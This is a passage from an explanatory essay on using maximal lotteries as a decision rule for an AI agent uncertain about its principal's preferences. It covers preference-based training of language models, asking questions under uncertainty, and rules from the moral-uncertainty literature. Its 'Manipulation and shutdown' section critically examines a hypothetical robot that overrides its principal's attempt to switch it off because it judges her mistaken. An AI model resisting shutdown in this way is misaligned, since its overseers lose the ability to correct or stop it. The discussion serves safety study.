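This result requires voters to prefer whichever of two lotteries is more likely to produce the option they like better, however strong their preference between the options. If voters maximise expected utility instead, no method meets the conditions unless each voter sorts the options into two grades, such as acceptable and unacceptable. Candidate utility functions rank lotteries by expected utility, so the theorem doesn't apply to them unless the agent first discards everything but their rankings of the options.

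A maximal lottery can select an option that every candidate utility function rates below another, as the fruit case shows. Bob could roll a die and buy ten of whichever fruit comes up. Whether Ann likes apples, bananas or oranges, this has an expected utility of 10/3, while the basket has a utility of 1. The die therefore has a higher expected utility than the basket under every candidate, and Bob can tell this without a common scale. A maximal lottery still selects the basket, because whichever fruit Ann likes, the basket does better two times out of three. The possibility that Ann dislikes risk doesn't justify this choice. If she preferred one apple for certain to a one-third chance of ten, her utility function would not give ten apples ten times the value of one.

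Independence of irrelevant alternatives is also less convincing here. The usual way to measure how much someone prefers one outcome to another is to ask about gambles that involve a third. A rule that has to ignore the third outcome can't use this information. Excluding the information is reasonable when nobody can compare one voter's feelings with another's, but an agent with a single principal may have better grounds for comparison.

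### Training language models on many people's preferences

When developers use the rule to train language models, the voters are real people again. In the standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If people disagree, this works much like the Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how often voters prefer each option to the others and favours the options with the highest totals.

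In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) showed that an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback approximates a maximal lottery. It trains a model to produce responses that people prefer to a rival model's. The researchers tested both approaches by training a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 simulated comparisons and then asking it to name a favourite colour.

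| Simulated voters | Standard method | Method based on maximal lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| The same five, without green | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Three voters whose rankings form a cycle | Always one arbitrary colour | Each colour about a third of the time |

In the first row, three of the five voters put blue first, but red has seven wins in total and blue has six. Removing green, which nobody put first, changes the standard method's answer. The experiment confirms the theory in a case simple enough to work out by hand, but it doesn't show how either method performs with real people or longer responses.

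*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that if there are no ties, Nash learning mixes responses exactly when no response beats all the others. It also shows that a response that beats all the others becomes very unlikely as the number of responses grows, if people's rankings are random and no response is too heavily favoured. Political elections usually have such a winner, but they have far fewer options. Mixing can be valuable when the voters are people, because minorities then get the response they prefer some of the time. Bob gains nothing similar by mixing, because Ann is one person with one favourite fruit.

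A lottery doesn't protect every minority, though. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues used the rule to compare language models in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) and found that it can favour models that do very badly for some groups of users. They propose a version that guards against the worst plausible change in the mix of voters.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) also describes a theoretical argument for the rule. It concerns methods that use only anonymous comparisons to try to maximize people's average utility. The argument assumes that people choose less consistently when they care less about the difference, so their choices reveal a little about how much they care. Under that assumption, a maximal lottery's worst-case loss of average utility is about as small as any such method can achieve. This is a good reason to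 use one when developers have only comparisons, but an agent with candidate utility functions has more information, since each candidate specifies how much better one outcome is than another.

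## Would an agent that uses a maximal lottery ask?

If Bob, the robot buying fruit, could ask Ann for free which kind she likes, he would. Asking and then buying ten pieces of her favourite beats buying the basket, whichever kind she likes. It also beats buying ten apples, unless apples are her favourite, when the two tie. *Maximal lotteries for value learning* proves a general version of this result for free questions. The same rule gives strange results if asking has any downside, however small.

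### When asking is free

Suppose the principal has a switch that is off at first. If candidate utility function uᵢ is correct, she turns it on with probability P(on | i), and the agent knows these probabilities. The agent can look at the switch before acting, and looking loses nothing under any candidate. Let A be a maximal lottery for the agent's credences after it sees that the switch is on, and let B be one for its credences after it sees that the switch is off. According to the theorem, "look, then follow A if the switch is on and B if it is off" is a maximal lottery for the whole problem.

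To prove this, call that policy L and let R be any rival. R may do different things when the switch is on and when it is off, or the same thing in both cases if it doesn't look. The margin of L over R is

M(L, R) = P(on) × M_on(A, R) + P(off) × M_off(B, R)

where M_on and M_off are margins under the credences the agent would have after looking. A is a maximal lottery when the switch is on, so nothing R does in that case can make the first margin negative. The same holds for B and the second margin. The sum is therefore never negative, which is what it takes for L to be a maximal lottery.

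The argument works for any number of possible answers. It resembles Good's proof because in both, the agent picks the best response to each answer separately. The argument also relies on Bob and his imagined rival Carl living in identical worlds, so that both would see the same switch.

In the cake or death problem with even credences, making a cake ties with causing three deaths, but asking beats both. Suppose Bob asks and obeys while Carl makes a cake without asking. If the principal wants cakes, they do equally well and a coin flip decides the winner. If she wants deaths, Bob wins. His chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3/4, and it is the same if Carl causes the deaths instead.

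An unreliable answer can also be useful. Let *p* be the agent's credence in the cake candidate, at least one half, and suppose the answer is right with probability *q*. Obeying the answer does better than simply making a cake if the principal wants deaths and the answer is right, and worse if she wants cakes and the answer is wrong. The margin is

(1 − p) × q − p × (1 − q) = q − p

So the agent obeys the answer if it is more reliable than the agent's own best guess. At even credences, an answer that is right 51% of the time is enough, while an averaging agent needs one that is right more than 75% of the time. At other credences, the averaging agent can follow an answer that the agent using a maximal lottery ignores. If *p* is 0.8 and the answer is right 75% of the time, hearing "death" lowers the credence in cake to about 0.57. An agent using a maximal lottery still makes the cake, so it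 gains nothing by asking. An averaging agent switches to the deaths, because 0.57 is below its threshold of 3/4.

The mixed problem, in which a source offers to say whether the moral task is the hard one, also gives the agent no reason to avoid listening. The post uses the 2014 version, in which the hard task succeeds a tenth of the time. If the agent will never find out which task is hard, the statement doesn't help it choose, and listening ties with not listening. If it will find out, and the source is equally likely to identify the hard task or the easy one as moral, an agent that doesn't listen does best to try the easy task. A listener does the same when the easy task is the moral one. When the hard task is the moral one, the listener succeeds one time in ten and the other agent never does. Listening therefore wins by a margin of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

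The post presents this as an advantage over designs that suffer from motivated value selection, the fault Armstrong described. But the advantage doesn't come from the maximal lottery, because an averaging agent also has no reason to avoid free answers if it has a single prior over what the principal wants and how she would answer, as the agent in the theorem does.

### When asking has a cost

The post's theorem covers only questions that don't lower utility, but we can use the same margins to work out what happens when they do. Suppose asking lowers the utility of the outcome by a small amount *c*, whichever candidate is correct. In cake or death, an agent that asks and obeys now gets 1 − *c* if the principal wants cakes and 3 − *c* if she wants deaths. Making a cake without asking is better in the first case, because 1 is more than 1 − *c*, and worse in the second, so at even credences the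 two policies tie. Asking also ties with causing the deaths, as long as *c* is below 1. Even if *c* is a millionth, asking loses all the advantage it had when *c* was zero.

More generally, let *p* be the agent's credence in the candidate it thinks most likely. Acting on that candidate without asking is better if it is correct, since the agent saves the cost. Asking is better if it is wrong, provided the cost doesn't use up the benefit. The margin of asking over acting on the best guess is therefore

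(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

This formula does not include the cost *c*. If any candidate has a credence above one half, the agent acts on it without asking, however small *c* is. For example, an agent with a credence of 0.51 in the death candidate would cause three deaths, even if it could find out whether its principal wanted a cake by giving up a thousandth of a unit.

With three or more candidates, the agent can make the opposite mistake. Suppose Bob thinks apples, bananas and oranges are equally likely to be Ann's favourite, and asking her uses up some of his fruit money. Asking still beats buying ten apples unless Ann's favourite is apples, so its margin is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. It also beats the basket as long as Bob can still buy more than one piece of her favourite. Bob would therefore give up eight of his ten pieces to ask. If his money could buy a thousand pieces, he would give up 998 to ask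 and bring Ann two, although picking a fruit at random would get her about 333 pieces of her favourite on average.

The next table compares him with an agent that averages over the candidates.

| Case | Most that an averaging agent would give up for the answer | Most that an agent using a maximal lottery would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Cake or death, credence in cake 0.50 | 0.50 | Asking ties at any cost below 1 |
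| Cake or death, credence in cake 0.51 | 0.51 | Nothing |
| Cake or death, credence in cake 0.99 | 0.03 | Nothing |
| Three fruits, equally likely | 6⅔ pieces | 9 pieces |
| Apples 0.51, the others 0.245 each | 4.9 pieces | Nothing |

Between the last two rows, Bob goes from giving up nearly everything for an answer to giving up nothing, because one credence has moved past one half.

Designers could break the tie in the first row by telling the agent to ask whenever it is indifferent. That would not help in the second row, where the agent strictly prefers not to ask.

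A question can also have a cost under only some of the candidates. *Maximal lotteries for value learning* warns that an agent would struggle to learn anything if it started out nearly certain that its principal hates talking or being watched. With this rule, a much weaker suspicion can be enough. Let *s* be the agent's credence that its principal minds being asked, and suppose this has nothing to do with whether she wants cakes or deaths. The margin of asking over making a cake is then

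(1 − p) − p × s

If the agent is 90% sure that she wants cakes, this is positive only if *s* is below 1/9, so a 12% chance that the question would irritate her, however slightly, would stop the agent from asking.

### What the agent does with a certain answer

An answer that leaves no uncertainty still doesn't make the agent maximise its principal's utility. If it learns that she wants only wealth, it still takes the sure $10 over the 10% chance of $1,000.

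We can work out exactly when it will gamble. Suppose it must choose between a larger sum with probability *x* and a smaller sum with probability *y*, and that the two chances are independent. The larger sum does better whenever it pays out, which has probability *x*. The smaller one does better only if it pays out and the larger one doesn't, which has probability y × (1 − x). So the agent prefers the larger sum if x > y × (1 − x), or

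x > y / (1 + y)

When the smaller sum is certain, *y* is 1 and the threshold is one half. When both sums are unlikely, the threshold is only slightly below *y*, so the agent chooses almost entirely by which sum is more likely to pay. If it is offered a 10% chance of $1,000 or a 12% chance of $10, the threshold is about 0.107. Since *x* is only 0.10, the agent chooses the 12% chance of $10, which is worth $1.20 on average, compared with $100 for the other option.

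One possible repair is to compare prospects by their expected utility instead of by how they turn out. *Open Problem in Voting Theory*, a post on a related voting rule, defines a "maximal lottery-lottery" for a set of utility functions with probabilities attached. Each competitor draws a lottery at random from a mix of lotteries, and the one whose lottery has the higher expected utility wins. Under this rule, the gamble on $1,000 would beat the $10, and rolling a die to choose Ann's fruit would beat the basket. The post conjectures that a maximal lottery-lottery always exists, but describes this as an open problem. Von Neumann's theorem doesn't settle it, because there are infinitely many lotteries to choose from. Even with this repair, the agent would still refuse to pay for answers when one candidate utility function has a credence above one half, since that candidate would determine every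 choice.

### What the agent has to know already

The theorem takes the probabilities P(on | i) as given. A commenter on the post argued that this assumes away most of the problem. A real principal does much more than flip a switch, and everything she does is some evidence of what she wants, so the designers would first have to specify how the agent should interpret all of it.

The commenter thought the agent could not work this out for itself, because knowing what an action reveals is different from caring about it. An AI may know that people don't want it to destroy the world and destroy it anyway. Similarly, it may know how a sensible observer would revise the candidates without making those revisions part of its own goal. Training it on its score at the end of each episode might not help, since many ways of revising the candidates would score perfectly in training and go wrong later.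 The commenter saw more promise in using the rule to refine a design that already gets values approximately right.

This objection is good, but it also applies to an averaging agent, because Dewey's formula too leaves the designers to decide what counts as evidence for each candidate. It therefore gives no reason to prefer one rule for trading off candidates over the other. The post concedes that its agent needs a good model of the world and a prior that gives the correct utility function positive probability.

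### Manipulation and shutdown

The agent in the post judges every outcome by the utility function its principal had at the start, so it has no reason to change her tastes to make them easier to satisfy, unless she wants them changed. It also has a reason to avoid changing them by accident before it has learned them, because it would lose its best source of information about that original function.

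In the examples from Carroll and colleagues, this would protect Bob from becoming a conspiracy theorist but not Derek from becoming an unhappy poet. The post recognises that the agent would go on serving the principal's past self if her preferences changed naturally, and suggests episodes of no more than a few days, so that her preferences have little time to change. But each new episode would begin with the preferences she had at the end of the last one, so small accidental changes could add up without the agent counting them as a loss in any episode.

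The post is more tentative about shutdown. An agent that sees its principal reaching for the off switch may take this as evidence that it is doing harm and let her turn it off, or it may conclude that she has made a mistake. In the post's example, she can't find her purse and thinks the robot has stolen it, but the robot knows the purse has fallen under the couch. The robot decides to help her find the purse instead of letting her switch the robot off. That is fine if the robot is right, but the post says it could go wrong if the robot is mistaken.

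That mistake is more dangerous because the rule doesn't take the size of the stakes into account. Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.6 that its principal is confused, in which case switching it off would waste a few minutes, and a credence of 0.4 that she has noticed it is about to burn down the house. Carrying on is the better choice with probability 0.6, so the robot carries on. An averaging agent with the same credences would let her switch it off, as long as its candidate utility functions assigned a fire much lower utility than a short delay.

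### How much average utility can the rule lose?

However, a theorem in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) seems to limit the damage. The survey by Halpern and colleagues bases its argument for the rule on this theorem. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any choice of responses could achieve to the average utility that the method achieves. A distortion of 1 would be perfect.

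The theorem makes strong assumptions. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1. People choose noisily, in the same way as the professors who compared research papers, and all have the same reliability β. Someone whose utilities for two responses differ by *d* therefore picks the better one with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)). The number of comparisons also has to grow without limit, although each person needs to make only one. Under these assumptions, the distortion of a maximal lottery is at most

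(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

The maximal lottery's worst-case distortion is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10. For large β it is close to β/2. Gölz and colleagues also prove that no method that gets one comparison per person can guarantee a lower distortion. The standard training method's worst case is at least about β, roughly twice as bad.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. Let f(d) be the probability that a person picks the better of two responses minus the probability that she picks the worse one, when their utilities to her differ by *d*. As *d* goes from 0 to 1, f(d) rises more and more slowly, so it lies between the straight line joining its two ends, whose slope is t = (e^β − 1)/(e^β + 1), and its tangent at 0, whose slope is β/2. So if a person gets utility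 *u* from the lottery's response and *v* from the response with the highest average utility, the margin of the first over the second is at most (β/2)u − tv. Averaged over everybody, a maximal lottery's margin against any response is never negative, so β/2 times its average utility must be at least *t* times the highest average utility, which rearranges to the bound.

The fruit case seems to contradict this. Bob buys the basket even if he could have bought a thousand apples, so the loss has no limit. But Bob's candidates never choose noisily, so a candidate on which Ann likes bananas counts as a full vote for the basket over a thousand apples, even though she gains only one banana.

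Suppose we replace the candidates with a large crowd of shoppers, a third of whom like each fruit, and divide all utilities by the number of pieces, N, so that they lie between 0 and 1. A shopper who likes apples will nearly always choose N apples over the basket. One who likes bananas gains only 1/N from the basket, so if N is large she chooses almost at random. The basket beats the apples only if

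2 × f(1/N) > f(1 − 1/N)

For ten pieces of fruit, this requires a β of about 11 or more. The bound at that β is 5.5, which is consistent with the actual loss of 10/3 from choosing the basket. For a thousand pieces, β would have to be about 1,100, where the bound is 550 and the loss is 333. As β grows, choices become perfectly reliable and the bound goes to infinity. Brodkey and colleagues explain that such comparisons no longer show how strongly anyone prefers one response to another, because that information came from the noise.

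An agent could imitate this by counting f(d) of a win instead of a whole one. It would then also take into account how little utility is lost by asking a question. Suppose the agent in cake or death has a credence of 0.51 in cake, and asking lowers utility by 0.001. Dividing all utilities by 3 and setting β to 10 gives asking a margin of about 0.49 over making the cake, compared with −0.02 under the original rule. With a very small β, f(d) is almost proportional to *d*, and the agent behaves like one that averages. But to weight wins this way, the agent needs to know how a cake compares with a death, and the appeal of maximal lotteries was that they don't need a common scale.

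A good average also doesn't guarantee a good result for each group of people, as Khalaf and colleagues found. Brodkey and colleagues designed a method that meets the same bound in every group specified in advance, even if the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for the ordinary method.

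Their simplest example closely resembles the cake or death problem with equal stakes. Half of the users get a utility of 1 from one response and 0 from another, and the other half get the reverse. If the system uses the same lottery for everyone, the average utility is one half. If it can tell which group each user belongs to, it can give everyone a utility of 1. An agent with one principal gains in the same way when she tells it which utility function is correct.

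Such an agent is also better placed than the theorem assumes, because the lower limit on distortion applies to a crowd of people who each make one comparison. Gölz and colleagues point out that if one person with fixed utilities made many noisy comparisons of each pair, her choices would reveal those utilities up to a constant, and the distortion would fall to 1. An agent that can keep asking the same principal can therefore learn how much she cares about each outcome, but a maximal lottery would not use that information.

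## What do other decision rules do with the same cases?

Philosophers have long debated what people should do when they are unsure which moral theory is true, a problem closely related to the agent's. Each theory a person takes seriously corresponds to a candidate utility function, and utility corresponds to "choiceworthiness", the strength of the reasons for an act if that theory is true. Most of the rules in this literature work just as well for an agent that is unsure what its principal wants. Two older rules, maximin and minimax regret, come from statistics.

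*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Susan, who can give some medicine to a sick human, give it to a sick chimpanzee, or split it between them. She thinks the chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to matter a great deal or not at all. Giving all the medicine to either patient is right on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while splitting it is slightly wrong on both. Splitting looks sensible, even though Susan is certain it is wrong. Cake or death has no such middle option.

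### Averaging over the candidates

So far, our agent has mostly maximised expected utility across the candidates. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this rule for theories whose units we can compare, and Riedener (2021) defends it in *Uncertain Values* for theories of which outcomes are good.

The main argument is that uncertainty about values should be treated like any other uncertainty. The 1,000th decimal digit of π could not have been different, but it still makes sense for someone who doesn't know it to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is a 7. *Moral Uncertainty* adds the case of Sophie, who is sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, she might have to find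 out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken.

### Why the units may not match

Averaging needs a way to compare one candidate's units with another's. Measuring utility by gambles doesn't provide one, because it fixes how the utilities within a candidate compare but not the zero point or the size of the unit. For example, a function that gives 1 point per death describes the same preferences as one that gives a tenth of a point. At even credences, our agent causes three deaths if it uses the first function. If it uses the second, the deaths have an expected value of only 0.15, compared with 0.5 for the cake, so it makes the cake. The principal's choices between gambles would never show which function to use.

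Riedener points out that even a comparison within one theory needs explaining. If someone claims that saving Edward is 3.7 times as good as saving Charlotte, they might mean that saving ten people like Edward is exactly as good as saving thirty-seven like Charlotte. Comparisons between theories are harder to explain in a similar way, and the philosopher Edward Gracely called them "essentially meaningless".

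Two theories can agree about a yardstick and still not yield a consistent scale. If an hour of free time were worth the same under the cake and death candidates, the agent could use it as a yardstick and measure cakes and deaths in hours. But MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord compare utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, with a form of prioritarianism that adds up the square roots of people's wellbeing and so favours the worse off. Both imply that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one. Suppose a drug would give each person nine more years. If they are 16, saving one is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to a utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to a prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If they are 64, one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian units.

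MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that many theories share a scale that belongs to none of them. An agent can't easily find a common scale by questioning a single principal. If she wants cakes, it can ask how many hours she would give up for one, but she can't easily say how many she would give up for a death if she were someone who wanted deaths.

### When an improbable candidate decides

Even with a common scale, averaging can let a very improbable candidate settle the matter if its stakes are high enough. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives this example:

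| | Moderate theory (credence 0.99999) | Fanatical theory (credence 0.00001) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First act | 10 | 5 | About 10 |
| Second act | 5 | 1,000,000 | About 15 |

Averaging selects the second act, although it is almost certainly worse. Similarly, suppose our agent can make one cake or cause a million deaths, and is 99.999% sure that its principal wants cakes rather than deaths. The deaths have an expected utility of 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10 and the cake has about 1, so if the agent doesn't ask, it causes the deaths.

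Asking the principal might not prevent this unless her answers are perfectly reliable. If she reports her wishes correctly 90% of the time, hearing "cake" lowers the agent's credence in the death candidate to about 1 in 900,000. The expected value of a million deaths is then still about 1.1, so the agent causes them anyway.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that the same problem arises with uncertainty about ordinary facts. An agent that maximises expected value should apparently hand its wallet to a mugger who promises an astronomical reward, so whatever solves that problem will probably solve this one. Baker doubts it. One popular solution is to put a ceiling on utility. If we convert the numbers in Baker's table using a curve that levels off at 100, the first act scores about 10 and the second about 5, as we wanted. But the ceiling also hides real differences in value. Suppose one act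 is worth 100,000 under a theory with a credence of 0.49, and another is worth 10,000 under a theory with a credence of 0.51. Each now scores about 100 if its theory is true, so the agent picks the second because its theory is slightly more likely. The agent may also be unsure whether a ceiling is appropriate at all.

Baker raises the further difficulty that any theory has amplified versions, which rank every act the same way but have higher stakes. This is especially awkward for an agent that learns by asking, because a candidate that gives each death 1 point and one that gives it a billion points predict the same answer to every question about which of two gambles the principal prefers. Her answers therefore can't help the agent choose between the two candidates, though they can make it doubt both.

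Some philosophers would accept a degree of fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, cite an argument by Nick Beckstead that any rule that avoids fanaticism must be timid, meaning that it sometimes rejects a slightly lower chance of success however much larger the prize becomes.

### Following the most probable candidate

An agent can avoid both problems by acting on whichever candidate it thinks most likely. Gracely defended this rule for moral theories in 1996, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman developed it in 2014 under the name "My Favourite Theory". The rule doesn't require a common scale, and an improbable candidate can't override a more probable one.

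However, the rule ignores stakes that most people would want to count. An agent following it will choose an act that it is 51% sure is slightly better than the alternative and 49% sure is disastrous. The rule would also never recommend splitting Susan's medicine, because no theory she believes possible ranks that option first.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think the deeper problem is how to count theories. Suppose our agent is 60% sure that its principal wants cakes and 40% sure that she wants deaths, so it plans to make an iced cake. Then it realises that "wants cakes" covers two candidates, one that counts all cakes and one that counts only iced ones, each 30% likely. The death candidate is now the most probable, so the agent causes three deaths, although the iced cake is still the better choice under both cake candidates.

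Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two theories should count as one if the agent is certain it will never face a choice on which they differ. But theories that differ only in rare cases would still count separately, so an agent with 2% credence in one theory and 1% in each of 98 variants of its rival would follow the first, even when what it recommends is wrong according to all 98 variants.

A natural fix is to pick the act that is most likely to be best, since that choice doesn't depend on how one counts the candidate utility functions. With only two acts, this rule gives the same result as a maximal lottery, except in ties. The rule still doesn't account for stakes or compromises.

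### Giving each candidate equal say

Another approach keeps the averaging but first puts the candidates on a common scale by a fixed procedure. Ted Lockhart proposed the simplest version, range normalisation, in 2000. It rescales each candidate's utilities so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for all candidates. In cake or death, one cake and three deaths then each count for 1, so an agent with even credences is indifferent between them.

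MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, judge normalisation methods by whether they give equally credible theories equal influence. They argue that range normalisation fails this test because it gives too much influence to theories that sort nearly everything into two groups. In their example, a murderer is at someone's door, and a lie would save that person's family. The person has a 1% credence that lying is absolutely wrong and a 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Range normalisation makes lying under the first theory as bad as ten billion lives of agony under the second, so the person must tell the truth.

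They prefer variance normalisation, which equalises how widely utilities spread around their average. Suppose two candidates score ten options. The first gives five options 0 and five 1, while the second gives one option 0, one 1 and eight 0.5. Range normalisation leaves both unchanged. Variance normalisation divides each candidate's utilities by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 for the first and about 0.22 for the second. The gap between best and worst becomes 2 for the first and about 4.5 for the second, so the first has less influence over choices between extremes. With only two options, as in cake or death, the two methods agree.

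Both methods can make a choice depend on options that nobody would pick. Suppose our agent could also teach a first-aid course so badly that it causes nine deaths, and that doing so makes no cake. The death candidate gives this option −9, so its range grows from 3 to 12, and preventing three deaths is now worth only a quarter of a unit on the common scale. The cake candidate's range is still 1, so a cake is still worth a full unit. Our agent was indifferent before, but now makes the cake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only over options that no other option beats under every candidate, which would exclude the course. This doesn't remove every such effect. According to Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no normalisation that respects unanimous preferences can be independent of irrelevant alternatives unless it lets one candidate dictate.

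Baker objects that equal influence is the wrong goal. Suppose someone thinks two views are equally likely to be true: Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor, and Dudeism, a joke religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski* that tells people to take it easy. Singer's view should get more of that person's time and money, because much more is at stake if it is true. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord can partly answer this. They would normalise over all the choices a person might face, so a particular choice can still matter more under one theory than another. But a theory on which nothing ever matters much would still gain influence, and so would the hypothesis that a principal is too easygoing to mind what her agent does. Normalising over every possible choice is also hard in practice.

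### Scoring by rank

If a theory only ranks acts and doesn't measure how much better one is than another, it has no values to average or normalise. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend a version of the Borda count for such theories. An act's score under each theory is the number of acts ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The rule multiplies each score by the agent's credence in that theory, adds up the results and picks the act with the highest total.

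They illustrate it with Julia, a judge who is nearly sure that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. She can convict him, order a retrial or acquit him.

| Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| 0.34 | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| 0.31 | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

If she follows the most probable theory, she convicts. Under the Borda rule, convicting scores −0.60, a retrial 0.68 and acquitting −0.08, so she orders a retrial, which no theory ranks last.

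A retrial also beats each alternative head to head, so any Condorcet rule, which always picks such a winner, would agree. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject Condorcet rules for another reason. They describe a military commander who has four plans, A to D, and picks the one whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. When she becomes more confident in a theory that ranks the plans C, D, B, A, her choice switches from D to B, which that theory ranks lower. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet rule that doesn't use chance can go wrong in this way. The maximal lottery does use chance, and in the commander's case it changes for the better according to that theory.

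Borda scoring has its own problem, which is that adding an option can change which of the existing options wins. Suppose the agent is 55% sure that its principal wants cakes. If it can only make a cake or cause three deaths, the cake scores 0.1 and three deaths score −0.1, so it makes the cake. If it discovers that it could also cause just two deaths, the cake scores 0.2, but three deaths score 0.35 because they now rank above two options under the candidate utility function that favors deaths, so the agent causes three deaths.

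Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that Borda scoring implicitly gives a scale to theories that don't have one. With three acts, for example, it places the middle one exactly halfway between the others. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend equal steps between ranks as the neutral default, but recommend Borda scoring only when theories do no more than rank the acts. Our agent's candidate utility functions contain more information than rankings, so even the rule's defenders wouldn't use it here.

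### Guarding against the worst case

Maximin picks the option whose lowest utility under any candidate is highest. Abraham Wald built a theory of statistical decisions on this rule in the 1940s. Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 as a less pessimistic alternative. An option's regret under a candidate is how far it falls short of the best available option, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The economist Charles Manski has defended minimax regret for choosing medical treatments and public policies when the evidence leaves important questions open.

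Both rules ignore credences, so an agent that is 99.9% sure its principal wants cakes acts just as it would at even odds. Defenders reply that the rules are meant for cases where nobody has credible probabilities. That is a good reason to use them with a principal the agent knows nothing about, but not with one it has served for several years.

Minimax regret and maximin also need a way to compare utilities across candidates. Minimax regret, like averaging, needs comparable units, and maximin needs comparable zero points as well. If we add 10 to every utility under the death candidate, its ranking of the actions stays the same, but its utilities are now always higher than the cake candidate's. A maximin agent would then consider only the cake candidate and make the cake.

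Under minimax regret, adding an option can change the agent's choice even if the agent doesn't choose the new option. If our agent can't mix, it causes three deaths, because doing so falls short by at most 1, while making the cake could fall short by 3. Suppose it could also hold a charity bake sale that makes five cakes and pays for treatment that prevents ten deaths.

| Option | Shortfall if the cake candidate is correct | Shortfall if the death candidate is correct | Largest shortfall |
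|---|---|---|---|
| One cake | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Three deaths | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Bake sale | 0 | 13 | 13 |

The agent rejects the bake sale but switches from deaths to cake. A defender could say that how much the principal has missed does depend on which options were available.

### Bargaining between candidates

The last approach gives each candidate a negotiator. Nick Bostrom and others proposed a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt recount in the 2024 version of their paper. In Baker's description, each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and they debate and bargain over what to do. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) describes a related scheme in which each theory's representative gets a share of the person's resources in proportion to the theory's credence and can trade with the others. A parliament gives no definite answer until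 someone specifies how the bargaining works.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use John Nash's bargaining solution to formalize bargaining among the candidate utility functions. The rule starts from a disagreement point, which is the utility each candidate assigns to the outcome if bargaining fails. For each option, the rule raises every candidate's gain over that point to the power of the agent's credence in that candidate, then multiplies the results. It picks the option with the largest product.

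In cake or death, we can set the disagreement point at the worst outcome for each candidate, which is 0. If the agent makes the cake with probability *x* and has a credence of *p* in the cake candidate, the product is

x^p × [3(1 − x)]^(1 − p)

The 3 doesn't affect the choice because it multiplies the product by the same amount for every *x*. The product is largest when *x* = *p*, so the agent makes the cake with a probability equal to its credence that cake is right. It would do the same if it could cause a million deaths, so in this case the rule isn't fanatical and needs no common scale.

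The rule also favors compromises. If two options have utilities (1, 0) and (0, 1) under two theories, and a third has (0.7, 0.7), the rule selects the third whenever the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7.

But its advice depends on how one divides up decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between two theories, with these utilities:

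| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Give to homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If she treats this as one decision, she lets two die and gives to reduce extinction risk, which has a utility of 9 under both theories. If she treats it as two decisions, she follows the rule by tossing a coin for each, and her expected utility is 0 under both theories. An agent that handled its principal's requests one at a time could lose utility in the same way.

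The rule also treats a weighted coin toss as equivalent to a real compromise. For example, it may be indifferent between splitting a charity budget evenly and tossing a coin to decide which charity gets everything, although people who like to split their donations usually wouldn't be happy with the coin toss. Choosing a different disagreement point can bring fanaticism back. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that averaging with suitable normalisation is better.

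### The rules side by side

We compare the rules on cake or death at even credences, where the agent can make one cake or cause three deaths. If the agent makes the cake with probability *x*, its utility is *x* under the cake candidate and 3(1 − *x*) under the death candidate. For the last two columns, we assume, as before, that asking lowers utility by *c* whichever candidate is correct, so an agent that asks and obeys gets 1 − *c* or 3 − *c* respectively.

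| Rule | Chance of making the cake without asking | Most it gives up to ask, without mixing | Most it gives up to ask, if it can mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Most probable candidate | Any (tie) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Range normalisation, then averaging | Any (tie) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
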